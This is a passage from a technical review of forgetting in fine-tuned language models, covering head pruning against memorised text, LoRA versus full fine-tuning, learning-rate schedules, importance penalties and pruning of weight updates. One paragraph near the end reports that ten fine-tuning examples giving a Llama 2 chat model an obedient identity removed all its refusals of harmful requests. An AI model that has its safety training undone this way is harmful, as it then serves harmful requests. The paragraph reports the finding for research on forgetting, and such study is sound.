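A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks (experts), lost far less. Zhang and colleagues removed 70% of the experts from a model with 35 billion weights, and accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.37 points. Each token still passed through eight experts. But the tests covered only household commands, and the removed experts may have been important for other subjects.

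### Verbatim recall of training text

Losing stored information can also be useful, because language models sometimes reproduce passages of training data word for word, which can expose private details or copyrighted text. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) tried to reduce this by removing attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each select which earlier tokens to draw on.

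The researchers gave every attention head a switch and trained only the switches, with a penalty for each head left on and another if the model's predictions on Wikipedia text got worse. They then gave the model the first 32 tokens of known training passages and counted how many it could still continue with the next 32 tokens exactly right. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results of five attempts.

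| Model | Heads removed | Passages reproduced | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| | 729 of 1,200, chosen | 473 | 9.16 |
| | 729 of 1,200, random | 330 | 146.82 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | None | 20,000 | 7.56 |
| | 396 of 1,024, chosen | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| | 396 of 1,024, random | 4,326 | 18.30 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | None | 20,000 | 6.90 |
| | 374 of 1,024, chosen | 3,500 | 6.73 |
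| | 374 of 1,024, random | 4,751 | 17.20 |

Comparing the trained switches with random removal is essential because a broken model cannot reproduce memorised passages. In GPT-2 XL, removing heads at random reduced recall even more than the trained switches did, but it also ruined the model's predictions. In both Pythia models, the trained switches left fewer memorised passages than random removal did, and much better predictions. The Pythia results are also more reliable, because the paper lists identical counts for GPT-2 XL after randomly removing 729 heads and 558 heads, which looks like a copying error.

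The effect on the model's confidence was also selective. In GPT-2 XL, the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens fell by about half on memorised passages, from 7.68 to 3.86, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other passages.

The improved perplexity does not show that the pruned models are better in general, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the heads for their effect on Wikipedia text and then measured perplexity on other text from the same collection. The models may have specialised in that text and become worse at things the study did not test, including recalling facts.

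Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) found a less favourable trade-off in an earlier study, *Pruning as a Defense*. They removed the smallest weights from Pythia models of five sizes. The largest, with 12 billion weights, reproduced 2.2% of sampled training passages before pruning. Pruning only the attention layers cut this to 0.8% but raised perplexity from 7.42 to 10.79. Pruning only the last quarter of the layers cut it to 1.0% and raised perplexity to 8.33. The study did not include random pruning as a control, so general damage to the model may explain part of the drop in reproduced passages.

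Both studies generated text by always taking the most likely next token, so neither shows that the training text can't be extracted. A passage that no longer appears under this method may still appear with a longer prompt, random sampling or a deliberate attempt to extract it.

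## Low-rank updates, weight decay and dropout in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a language model forget things it knew, even though it removes no weights. Engineers often fine-tune with weight decay or dropout, which reduce overfitting, or with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory by training far fewer parameters. All three restrict training, so they might also limit forgetting. In experiments, weight decay and dropout have barely reduced forgetting. LoRA has often reduced it, but partly because the model learns less from fine-tuning, and a lower learning rate can have a similar effect.

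### Why preventing overfitting is not enough

A technique can stop a network from overfitting the new data without keeping it close to a solution that works for the old data. Weight decay, for example, pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their old values.

Dropout sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability at every training step and scales up the remaining outputs to keep the average signal the same. At a dropout rate of 10%, an output of 9 becomes 0 in one step out of ten and 10 in the other nine. Because any unit can be zeroed, the network cannot rely too heavily on a single one.

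Huang and Balestriero (2024), in *ALLoRA*, work out the average effect for linear models. With one weight w, an input x, a target y and a probability q of keeping the output, the average loss is

(y − wx)² + ((1 − q) / q) × (wx)²

The first part of the formula is the ordinary loss. The second is a form of weight decay scaled by the squared input, and at q = 0.9 it equals 0.11 × (wx)². The formula does not include the weight's old value, so there is little reason to expect dropout to protect earlier knowledge. Dropout also failed to scale beyond a few tasks in the permuted-digit experiments.

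### How low-rank adaptation works

LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains an update to add to them. For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns,

new matrix = old matrix + (α / r) × A × B

Here A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that scales the update. The rank r is usually between 8 and 64. B starts at zero, so the model's outputs are unchanged when training begins.

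A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 numbers each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the total. At rank 256, it trains 2.1 million, or 12.5%.

A low rank limits the form of the update but not its size. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, A is the column (1, −1), B is the row (0.5, 2) and the scale is 1. The update then changes the two outputs by

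(first input − second input) × (0.5, 2)

All four weights change, but an input of (3, 3) gives the same outputs as before. With an input of (3, 1), the outputs change by 1 and 4. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the effect of a rank-16 update similarly depends on only 16 combinations of the inputs, and is zero when all 16 are zero. This could protect old abilities, but nothing in LoRA steers training towards combinations that are usually near zero on old text, and the numbers in A and B can grow as large as needed to fit the new data.

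Weight decay and dropout have a different effect when applied to LoRA's own parameters. They shrink the update towards zero, which pulls the model back towards its pretrained state. Huang and Balestriero show that dropout does this only on average, over many steps. The error in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, and in their tests, hundreds of random draws still gave a poor estimate. They conclude that in short fine-tuning runs, the noise from dropout outweighs its benefit as regularisation. They studied overfitting, so the effect on forgetting remains open.

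### Code and mathematics in Llama 2

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, on Llama-2-7B. They trained the model on code or mathematics in two ways:

- **Continued pretraining** used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python programs or web pages about mathematics.
- **Instruction fine-tuning** used questions with answers, 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, with up to 16 passes through the data.

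They measured learning with the GSM8K school mathematics problems and 164 programming problems, where a program had to pass every test supplied. To measure forgetting, they averaged the scores on three multiple-choice tests: choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday situation, working out what a pronoun refers to, and answering school science questions.

The table gives the results after 20 billion tokens of code.

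| | New programming problems | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2% | 63.5% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6% | 62.6% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3% | 54.5% |

All four models started from the same weights, so differences in the last column are differences in forgetting. Full fine-tuning produced the most learning and the most forgetting, and raising LoRA's rank increased both.

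Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will trivially forget less. It is fairer to compare the two methods at points in training where they had learned similar amounts. The next table makes this comparison from the paper's results, with LoRA at rank 256.

| New data | Method | Training | New task | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | Full | 4 billion tokens | 21.8% | 59.9% |
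| | LoRA | 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Code questions | Full | 8 passes | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| | LoRA | 4 passes | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Mathematics pages | Full | 4 billion tokens | 22.4% | 62.9% |
| | LoRA | 16 billion tokens | 20.3% | 62.0% |
| Mathematics questions | Full | 2 passes | 64.1% | 59.9% |
| | LoRA | 4 passes | 62.5% | 59.9% |

On raw code, LoRA's advantage in retaining old abilities shrinks from 7.2 points to 1.8, and LoRA needed five times as much text to reach that level. The best evidence for LoRA comes from the code questions, where it learned just as much and kept 18.5 points more of the old abilities.

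In mathematics, LoRA had no advantage over full fine-tuning, which learned slightly more and kept at least as much. But after training on 20 billion tokens of mathematics pages, full fine-tuning scored much higher than LoRA on the new problems (29.3% against 20.2%) and almost the same on the old abilities (61.8% against 61.6%).

The data probably explains part of the contrast. The mathematics pages are largely English sentences, so training on them also practises the English that the old tests require. The learning rate may also contribute, since a higher rate tends to cause more forgetting. In preliminary two-pass runs, the best rate for full fine-tuning was 0.00005 on the code questions and 0.00001 on the mathematics questions.

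Biderman and colleagues tested weight decay and dropout on the code questions only. They used two strengths of weight decay and two rates of attention dropout, which switches off random connections between positions in the text. With either technique, the model learned and forgot about as much as it did with plain full fine-tuning. Weight decay also made the model generally worse after 8 and 16 passes. Stronger settings might have reduced forgetting, but at the settings tested, neither technique protected against it nearly as well as LoRA.

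LoRA's protection weakened as training continued. At rank 256, the score on old abilities was 63.1% after four passes through the code questions and 51.7% after sixteen. On a broader mixture of conversations, mathematics, science and code, LoRA preserved old abilities better than full fine-tuning only when training ran longer. After two passes, the fully fine-tuned model had the best score on old abilities, at 66.0% compared with 64.9% to 65.3% for LoRA. After six passes it had the worst, at 62.1% compared with 62.9% to 65.7%.

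Biderman and colleagues examined the updates that full fine-tuning produced to find out why LoRA learned less from raw code. Even after 0.25 billion tokens, reproducing 90% of the variation in an update required a rank 10 to 100 times as high as LoRA normally uses. A low-rank update might still be enough to learn the task, since full fine-tuning is not designed to find one.

### When LoRA does not reduce forgetting

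Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) obtained the opposite result in *Forgetting in Language Models*, where LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. They pretrained a small model on educational web text and fine-tuned it on mathematics, mainly to test a penalty on changes in the model's outputs.

| | Biderman and colleagues | Marek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7 billion weights | 205 million weights |
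| New data | 73 million to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematics | 10 million tokens of mathematics, repeated |
| Learning rate | Chosen for each method by its performance on the new task | 0.00001 for every method |
| Optimiser | LionW | AdamW |
| Old abilities | Three multiple-choice tests | Prediction of pretraining text |

The shared learning rate may explain why LoRA learned less. In Biderman and colleagues' instruction fine-tuning, the best rates for LoRA were about ten times the best rates for full fine-tuning, so 0.00001 was probably too low for LoRA. But a low rate should also reduce forgetting, so it does not directly explain why LoRA forgot more. A shared rate cannot be the whole explanation either, because Biderman and colleagues also used 0.00001 for both methods on raw code, and LoRA forgot less there.

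Differences in training length and model size could also contribute. Marek and colleagues trained each model until its loss on unseen mathematics began to rise, so a model that learned slowly may have taken many more steps and drifted further from its starting point. In a small model, a low-rank update may have to make larger changes in the few directions available to it. Neither experiment tests these explanations, and Marek and colleagues do not state the rank they used.

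The conflict is smaller than it seems, because Marek and colleagues fine-tuned only on mathematics, where LoRA gave no clear protection against forgetting in Llama 2 either. Their result does show that a method that learns less does not necessarily forget less.

Later comparisons are also mixed. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) added knowledge to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at the same learning rate. On MMLU, the model learned to answer 168 questions it had previously got wrong with each method. It lost 188 that it had previously answered correctly with full fine-tuning, and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions, it lost 264 with full fine-tuning and 286 with LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found similar forgetting with the two methods. It suggests that translation was close to what the models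 could already do, so they did not need to change much.

LoRA reduced forgetting far more in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Despite forgetting less, the LoRA model had a lower final average accuracy (59.5%, against 64.5% with full fine-tuning), so it must have learned the tasks less well to begin with.

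*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with related methods that train few parameters. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, it had the highest, after the selection procedure picked an unusually high learning rate for it.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) gives the most direct explanation of the disagreement. It reproduces Biderman and colleagues' pattern when each method uses only the learning rate best for the new task. Lowering the rate makes full fine-tuning both learn and forget less. Across a range of rates, there was always a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. In the GPT-2 comparison, both methods used the same optimiser as pretraining, which may have helped full fine-tuning. If the result holds for larger models, the main reason to choose LoRA is to save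 memory.

### Small learning rates as regularisation

A low learning rate affects which solution training reaches, even though it adds no penalty to the loss. Researchers call this implicit regularisation. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each on conversations with an assistant, using a range of learning rates. When compared at points where they fitted the conversations equally well, the models trained at lower rates did better on six tests of general abilities, all covering material outside the fine-tuning data.

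Two models can fit the new data equally well but differ in how well they retain the old task. Suppose, for example, that a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0, and that the loss is ½w² on the old task and ½(w − 1)² on the new one.

| Learning rate | Steps | Final weight | Loss on new task | Loss on old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

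The large step overshoots the minimum at w = 1 and ends on the opposite side from the small steps. It reaches almost the same loss on the new task as they do, but causes eight times as much damage to the old task.

Rofin and colleagues measured something similar in real models. As they lengthened a training step, the model's internal features changed roughly in proportion to its length, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly. Larger steps therefore change the features more for the same improvement. Most of the difference between learning rates arose early in fine-tuning.

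The pretraining schedule also affects forgetting. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the model in a region of higher curvature, where later steps do more damage. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning increased suddenly for versions saved after the pretraining rate began to fall, though Rofin and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. Marek and colleagues provide some further support. They pretrained small models on English to the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish to the same loss, and found the least forgetting with a high rate in pretraining and a low rate in fine-tuning.

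Lower learning rates require more computation. Marek and colleagues found that below a certain rate, forgetting did not decrease further and the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the rate, so halving the rate doubles the computation.

A low learning rate can also prevent the model from learning the task when the number of passes is limited. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about 200 invented authors in at most five passes. The old-ability columns show the average change, in percentage points, on four tests of common sense, general knowledge and instruction following.

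| | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Old abilities | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Full, small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Pull towards old weights | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

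The small learning rate avoided most of the forgetting, but the models learned only about half as much. LoRA and a uniform pull towards the old weights allowed nearly full learning but gave moderate protection against forgetting.

FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, changes the learning rate during training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the rise in the old tasks' loss at each step is at most roughly

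constant × learning rate × √(current loss on the new data)

FINCH therefore divides a base learning rate by the square root of a running average of the loss, up to a maximum rate. When the average loss is 4, the rate is half what it would be at 1. Training steps are small while the loss on the new material is high and grow as it falls. The formula behind this schedule gives only an upper limit on the damage, so it is a reason to use the schedule but doesn't prove that the schedule is the best one.

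Across two models and three kinds of task, ordinary fine-tuning lost a total of 61.9 points and FINCH lost 3.9. However, after fine-tuning with FINCH on the new-facts task, the Qwen model's stated confidence matched its accuracy less well than before, though the decline was smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### An importance penalty on LoRA

A low learning rate slows changes to every weight, whether or not old abilities depend on it. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, are more selective. Their method, LaLoRA, applies the idea of elastic weight consolidation to LoRA's numbers:

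1. Add the matrices A and B to the pretrained model, with B at zero.
2. Compute the empirical Fisher information of each number in A and B on a little text that represents the old abilities.
3. Fine-tune on the new task with a penalty on changes to A and B, weighted by these values.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, the method stores 131,072 importance values instead of 16.8 million. This largely removes the memory problem that makes elastic weight consolidation hard to use on large models.

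Because B starts at zero, the penalty initially restrains only B and leaves A free. Suppose A and B each contain one number, a = 2 and b = 0, so the update is a × b = 0. A small change in a leaves the update at zero, so the gradient for a and its Fisher information are both zero, and only b has any measured importance. The same holds for full matrices.

Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on GSM8K at rank 16. They measured old abilities with the same three tests as Biderman and colleagues. To compute importance, they used one batch of examples from each test's dataset. They compared LaLoRA with a uniform penalty, which treats every number in A and B as equally important. The table gives averages over three runs, with λ set to favour either learning or retention.

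| | Old abilities | New mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Uniform penalty, for learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, for learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Uniform penalty, for retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA, for retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |

With λ set for learning, the two penalties performed almost identically, and both kept over 2 points more of the old abilities than LoRA alone without reducing learning. The importance values helped when λ was set for retention. The uniform penalty then kept 0.8 points more of the old abilities than the importance-weighted one but scored 5.6 points lower on the new problems, though that score had a standard deviation of 3.6 points between runs.

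The method estimated importance using examples from the same datasets later used to measure forgetting, which may have made the protection look broader than it was. But in another test, estimating importance from only the pronoun dataset or only the science dataset still reduced forgetting on all three datasets. More detailed estimates that included interactions between parameters were not clearly better than a single importance value for each parameter.

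### Weight decay and the ability to go on learning

Weight decay does help with loss of plasticity, a problem in continual learning where a network trained on a long series of tasks can gradually become worse at learning new ones. Unlike forgetting, loss of plasticity lowers the score on a new task measured immediately after training on that task.

Elastic weight consolidation causes a similar decline in the ability to learn new tasks by design, because its penalties accumulate. This loss of plasticity also occurs without such penalties. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks on long sequences of tasks, and the networks learned later tasks less and less well until they did no better than a shallow network. Weight decay reduced the decline. The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, reduced it further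 by repeatedly giving new random weights to a small share of the least used units.

Networks can adapt slowly after long training partly because their weights tend to grow. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth, but a weight of 10 by only a thousandth. Weight decay keeps the weights small enough for new training to change them, but the shrinkage also harms performance on any earlier task that relied on larger weights.

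In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that language models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from later fine-tuning. Stronger decay also reduced overfitting to the pretraining data and made the models' internal features easier to separate with a linear classifier. The amount of weight decay that gives the best predictions of pretraining text may therefore not produce the model that adapts best. The fine-tuning gains are on the new tasks, so they don't show that the model keeps more of its old abilities.

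## Pruning the changes made by fine-tuning

Low-rank updates and small learning rates restrict a model while it trains. Another approach lets fine-tuning change every weight freely and cancels most of the changes afterwards. An engineer subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get the update, sets most of the update to zero and adds the rest back:

final weights = old weights + pruned update

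Setting an entry of the update to zero returns that weight to its pretrained value, so 90% sparsity restores nine weights in ten. The network does not shrink, because the zeros are in the update and not in the weights.

The method needs only the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, without data or further training. It can work if the new task depends on few of the changes, and there is some evidence for this. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment that copied about 0.01% of a fine-tuned model's weights into the pretrained model and kept over 95% of the new task's performance.

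### A score for each change

The obvious way to prune an update is to remove its smallest entries. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, tried this on Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. One of the new tasks was RTE, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Below 90% sparsity, the model did about as well on RTE as before pruning, but its general abilities remained poor. Above 90%, its general abilities recovered but it did worse on RTE. The large changes needed for the new task apparently also cause much of the loss in general abilities.

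Huang and colleagues suspected that a change does more harm when it is large compared with the old weight. Their score therefore subtracts a penalty for relative change:

S = |ΔW| − avg|W| × |ΔW| / |W|

Here W is the old weight, ΔW is its change, and avg|W| is the average size of the old weights in the same matrix. The method removes the changes with the lowest scores. Take three weights with an average size of 7/3, or about 2.33:

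| Old weight | Change | Weight after fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −1.47 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | −0.07 |

If one change must be undone, magnitude pruning undoes the 0.4, while pruning by the new score undoes the 1.1. The weight of −1 then returns to its old value.

Taking |ΔW| out of both terms shows what the score favours:

S = |ΔW| × (1 − avg|W| / |W|)

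The bracket is negative whenever the old weight is smaller than average, so any change to such a weight gets a negative score, and the larger the change, the lower the score. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, 57.5% of them are smaller than average. At 90% sparsity, the surviving changes are then normally all to weights of above-average size.

Penalising relative change is justified by intuition, not by a derivation. Changing a weight by 1.1 changes a neuron's output by 1.1 times the input, whether the weight was originally 1 or 4. The estimate of the harm to an old task, ½·h·d², likewise contains the curvature h and the size of the change d, but not the old weight.

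Huang and colleagues tested the idea by keeping the changes that were largest relative to the old weights. After fine-tuning on Winogrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, and pruning to 50% sparsity, the model averaged 35.5% on four general tests, compared with 57.7% for magnitude pruning. This comparison is weak support for the idea because the paper's figures for magnitude pruning are inconsistent. For a model fine-tuned on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, and pruned to 90% sparsity, one table gives a general average of 62.1% and another gives 12.9%.

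### Results on Llama 3

The general average below covers exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The other new task, MedQA, is a set of medical questions. Huang and colleagues scored it by the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one. All figures are percentages, and all pruning is at 90% sparsity.

| | General, after RTE | RTE | General, after MedQA | MedQA |
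|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 62.0 | 81.9 | 62.0 | 55.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 14.0 | 89.0 | 45.0 | 63.6 |
| Penalty on absolute changes | 56.2 | 84.3 | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| LoRA | 62.0 | 86.6 | 56.5 | 64.0 |
| Average of old and new weights | 43.3 | 88.9 | 53.8 | 64.7 |
| Update pruned by magnitude | 46.5 | 90.1 | 41.9 | 63.3 |
| Update pruned by Wanda's score | 61.7 | 87.8 | 62.4 | 60.8 |
| Update pruned by the new score | 62.4 | 89.7 | 61.7 | 64.3 |

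Pruning with the new score kept all the learning on both tasks and restored nearly all the general ability. Pruning with Wanda's score, which multiplies each change by the size of its input, restored as much general ability but lost more of the new learning. Across eight new tasks, average general ability after pruning with the new score was within a quarter of a point of the pretrained model's.

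Pruning with this score also reduced forgetting caused by LoRA. After training on SQuAD, a reading test, removing 3% of the update raised the general average from 59.5% to 62.0% and lowered the SQuAD result from 64.8% to 64.4%. Removing 90% lowered the SQuAD result to 45.6%. Huang and colleagues think a low-rank update has fewer redundant entries to remove.

They also fine-tuned on two tasks in a row. Accuracy on RTE was 89.0% after the model was trained on it. Training on WikiQA next lowered this to 65.2% without pruning and 87.8% with it. When Winogrande was the second task, RTE accuracy fell to 71.6% without pruning and 88.2% with it. Pruning lowered accuracy on the second task by less than a percentage point in each case. These tests cover only two tasks at a time and don't compare pruning with any other method. The losses without pruning are also odd. Llama3-8B scored 81.9% on RTE before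 any fine-tuning, so a fall to 65.2% is far larger than forgetting the RTE examples would explain.

### A second test of the score

Abro and Tahir tested the same score on two smaller models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, again at 90% sparsity. They used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes as Huang and colleagues. The models recovered their old abilities, but this time they lost what they had newly learned. The table gives percentage accuracy on the new task.

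| Model | New task | Pretrained | Full fine-tuning | Update pruned by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | RTE | 84.8 | 95.0 | 84.8 |
| | MedQA | 63.1 | 75.3 | 60.9 |
| | Winogrande | 63.9 | 89.7 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RTE | 59.6 | 90.6 | 59.9 |
| | MedQA | 49.5 | 57.7 | 50.4 |
| | Winogrande | 52.1 | 84.4 | 51.8 |

The pruned models differ very little from the pretrained ones, so they were almost certain to regain their old abilities. The contradiction could come from the models or from a difference between the two implementations of the score, and neither paper shows which. Until the cause is known, the result on Llama3-8B is not a reliable guide to how the method will work on another model.

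The two studies also started from different results for full fine-tuning on RTE. In the first, it cut Llama3-8B's general average to 14.0%. In the second, it raised the average over nine other tests from 64.0% to 69.5% for Qwen and from 56.0% to 58.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning on RTE therefore does not always destroy a model's other abilities.

### Small weights in PackNet

PackNet puts new learning into the positions of the smallest weights, where this score would cancel it. Both methods can work because PackNet retrains the network on the old task without those weights and masks the new values whenever the network performs that task.

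A fine-tuned language model has no mask, and its old abilities still rely on the small weights. If a weight goes from −1 to 0.1, the change affects every old task that uses that weight.

This explains why changing a small weight can do harm in a fine-tuned model when it does none in PackNet. The score also assumes that changing a small weight does more harm than an equal change to a large one, which this does not explain.

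### Dropping and merging updates

Engineers also prune updates in order to combine several fine-tuned models into one. Abro and Tahir describe and test two of these methods.

DARE (2024) removes entries of the fine-tuning update at random with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p at 0.9, about one entry in ten remains and becomes ten times as large, which keeps the average update the same. In the original experiments, DARE could remove 90% to 99% of the entries with little loss in performance.

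TIES (2023) merges fine-tuned models by keeping only the largest entries of each model's update, choosing a sign for each weight, and averaging the changes that have that sign. If three models change a weight by 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, TIES chooses the positive sign because the positive changes have the larger total, and the merged change is 0.4, the average of 0.5 and 0.3. A plain average of all three would be 0.13. With a single fine-tuned model there are no conflicting signs, so TIES reduces to magnitude pruning.

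Both methods can preserve performance on the new task without restoring the old abilities. The next table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B after fine-tuning on Winogrande. It gives the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, as a share of the original length.

| Treatment of the update | Length left | GSM8K | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 57.1% | 89.7% |
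| DARE, half dropped | 116% | 56.3% | 89.6% |
| TIES, largest fifth kept | 100% | 57.3% | 89.8% |
| DARE without enlarging the rest | 35% | 92.4% | 79.7% |
| TIES, cut further | 50% | 92.7% | 68.0% |
| Average of old and new weights | 50% | 91.1% | 85.7% |
| Weak patterns removed | 50% | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| All removed (pretrained) | 0% | 93.0% | 63.9% |

Removing four-fifths of the update's entries left its norm unchanged, so those entries were close to zero and removing them had almost no effect. This may also be why magnitude pruning helped Llama3-8B so little below 90% sparsity. Performance on mathematics recovered only when the norm became much smaller.

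Part of the benefit of Huang and colleagues' score may also come from shrinking the update rather than from choosing the right entries. At equal sparsity, pruning by their score drops some large changes that magnitude pruning keeps, which leaves a shorter update, and they did not compare the two methods at equal update length. However, halving the update by averaging the old and new weights was not enough in their experiments, as it restored the general average only to 43.3% after RTE.

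The row "Weak patterns removed" is Abro and Tahir's own method, DG-Hard. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each a column times a row, with a number for its strength. Random fluctuations between batches of training data should produce many weak patterns, and the new task a few strong ones. For a square matrix, the method removes every pattern weaker than 2.858 times the median strength, a cut-off that statisticians derived for separating a signal from random noise. In one matrix from Llama-3.2-3B, 30 of 3,072 patterns survived. (The table shows a milder version, set to leave half the length.)

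Over both models and seven new tasks, DG-Hard reversed 80.9% of the damage to other abilities, and plain averaging reversed 76.3%. Each kept about 97% of the fine-tuned model's score on the new task. An engineer who cares only about the old abilities and the new task therefore loses little by averaging the weights, which is much simpler. On Llama, averaging had the better overall balance for four of the seven tasks, and DG-Hard for one. DG-Hard was clearly better only at keeping improvements that fine-tuning had caused on unrelated tests. It kept 73.1% of these improvements, while averaging kept 55.8%. Some of them seem to come from practice at answering multiple-choice questions. After training on medical questions, Qwen's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday situations continue, rose from 50.6% to 87.8%.

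### Apparent and real forgetting

All these repairs put old weights back, so they would restore an ability whether fine-tuning had erased it or only made it inaccessible. The scores of Huang and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models give reason to suspect that the abilities were only inaccessible. Guessing would earn 25% on the two exam tests, C-Eval and MMLU.

| Llama3-8B | C-Eval | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
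|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 43.9% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 59.1% |
| After RTE | 23.1% | 25.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| After WikiQA | 25.5% | 24.2% | 0% | 0% |
| After MedQA | 33.2% | 53.7% | 49.0% | 44.3% |

A model trained on thousands of examples with one- or two-word answers may answer everything that briefly. It would then fail every programming problem, and most mathematics problems that need working, without having lost its knowledge of either subject. This is a guess, because the paper does not show the models' answers, but it would be harder to explain how three passes through a set of sentence pairs could remove all programming ability. Abro and Tahir saw a similar collapse when training on MedQA cut Qwen's score on GSM8K from 93.0% to 1.1%. The same model still scored 26.4% on a set of harder mathematics problems, about half its original 53.2%, so it had evidently not lost the ability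 to calculate.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed a test that distinguishes the two cases. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

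To check whether the model still held the facts, the researchers briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. This training could teach the model how to answer, but it contained none of the facts in the test. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the model at the end of training, so only about 4 points of the final model's drop in accuracy came from lost facts.

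They found the same thing with safety training. A Llama 2 chat model refused every harmful request in a standard test. After fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, it refused none. Training it on ten more examples, this time of refusals, restored its score to about 99%.

A network can retain a fact and still fail to output it. Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 3, another old answer scores 2, and the best answer from the new data scores 1. If new training adds 4 to the score of every new answer, the last one rises to 5 and the network outputs it instead. The old answers have kept their order, so subtracting the 4 makes the right answer score highest again.

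In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a shift of this kind. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies whose answers overlapped only with B's. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training. After that, it declined slowly and permanently. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of A and B fell slowly from the start.

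They explain the collapse with a small mathematical model. Questions about different people have much in common, so when all the new answers lie in one region, training moves the internal signals for every question, including the old ones, in the same direction. The recovery comes from normalisation, a step that rescales each signal to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, the part of the signal that identifies the person shrinks as the shared part grows. Recalling the new facts also depends on the identifying part, so once the model has learned them, training reduces the shared shift again. Smaller changes that differ for each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

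Palit and colleagues restored a pretrained language model's recall of old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. This also prunes the update, but it removes far less than cancelling nine entries in ten. The result is somewhat at odds with DG-Hard, which keeps strong patterns and treats weak ones as the damage. A shift shared by all facts would probably form a strong pattern, so DG-Hard would keep it.

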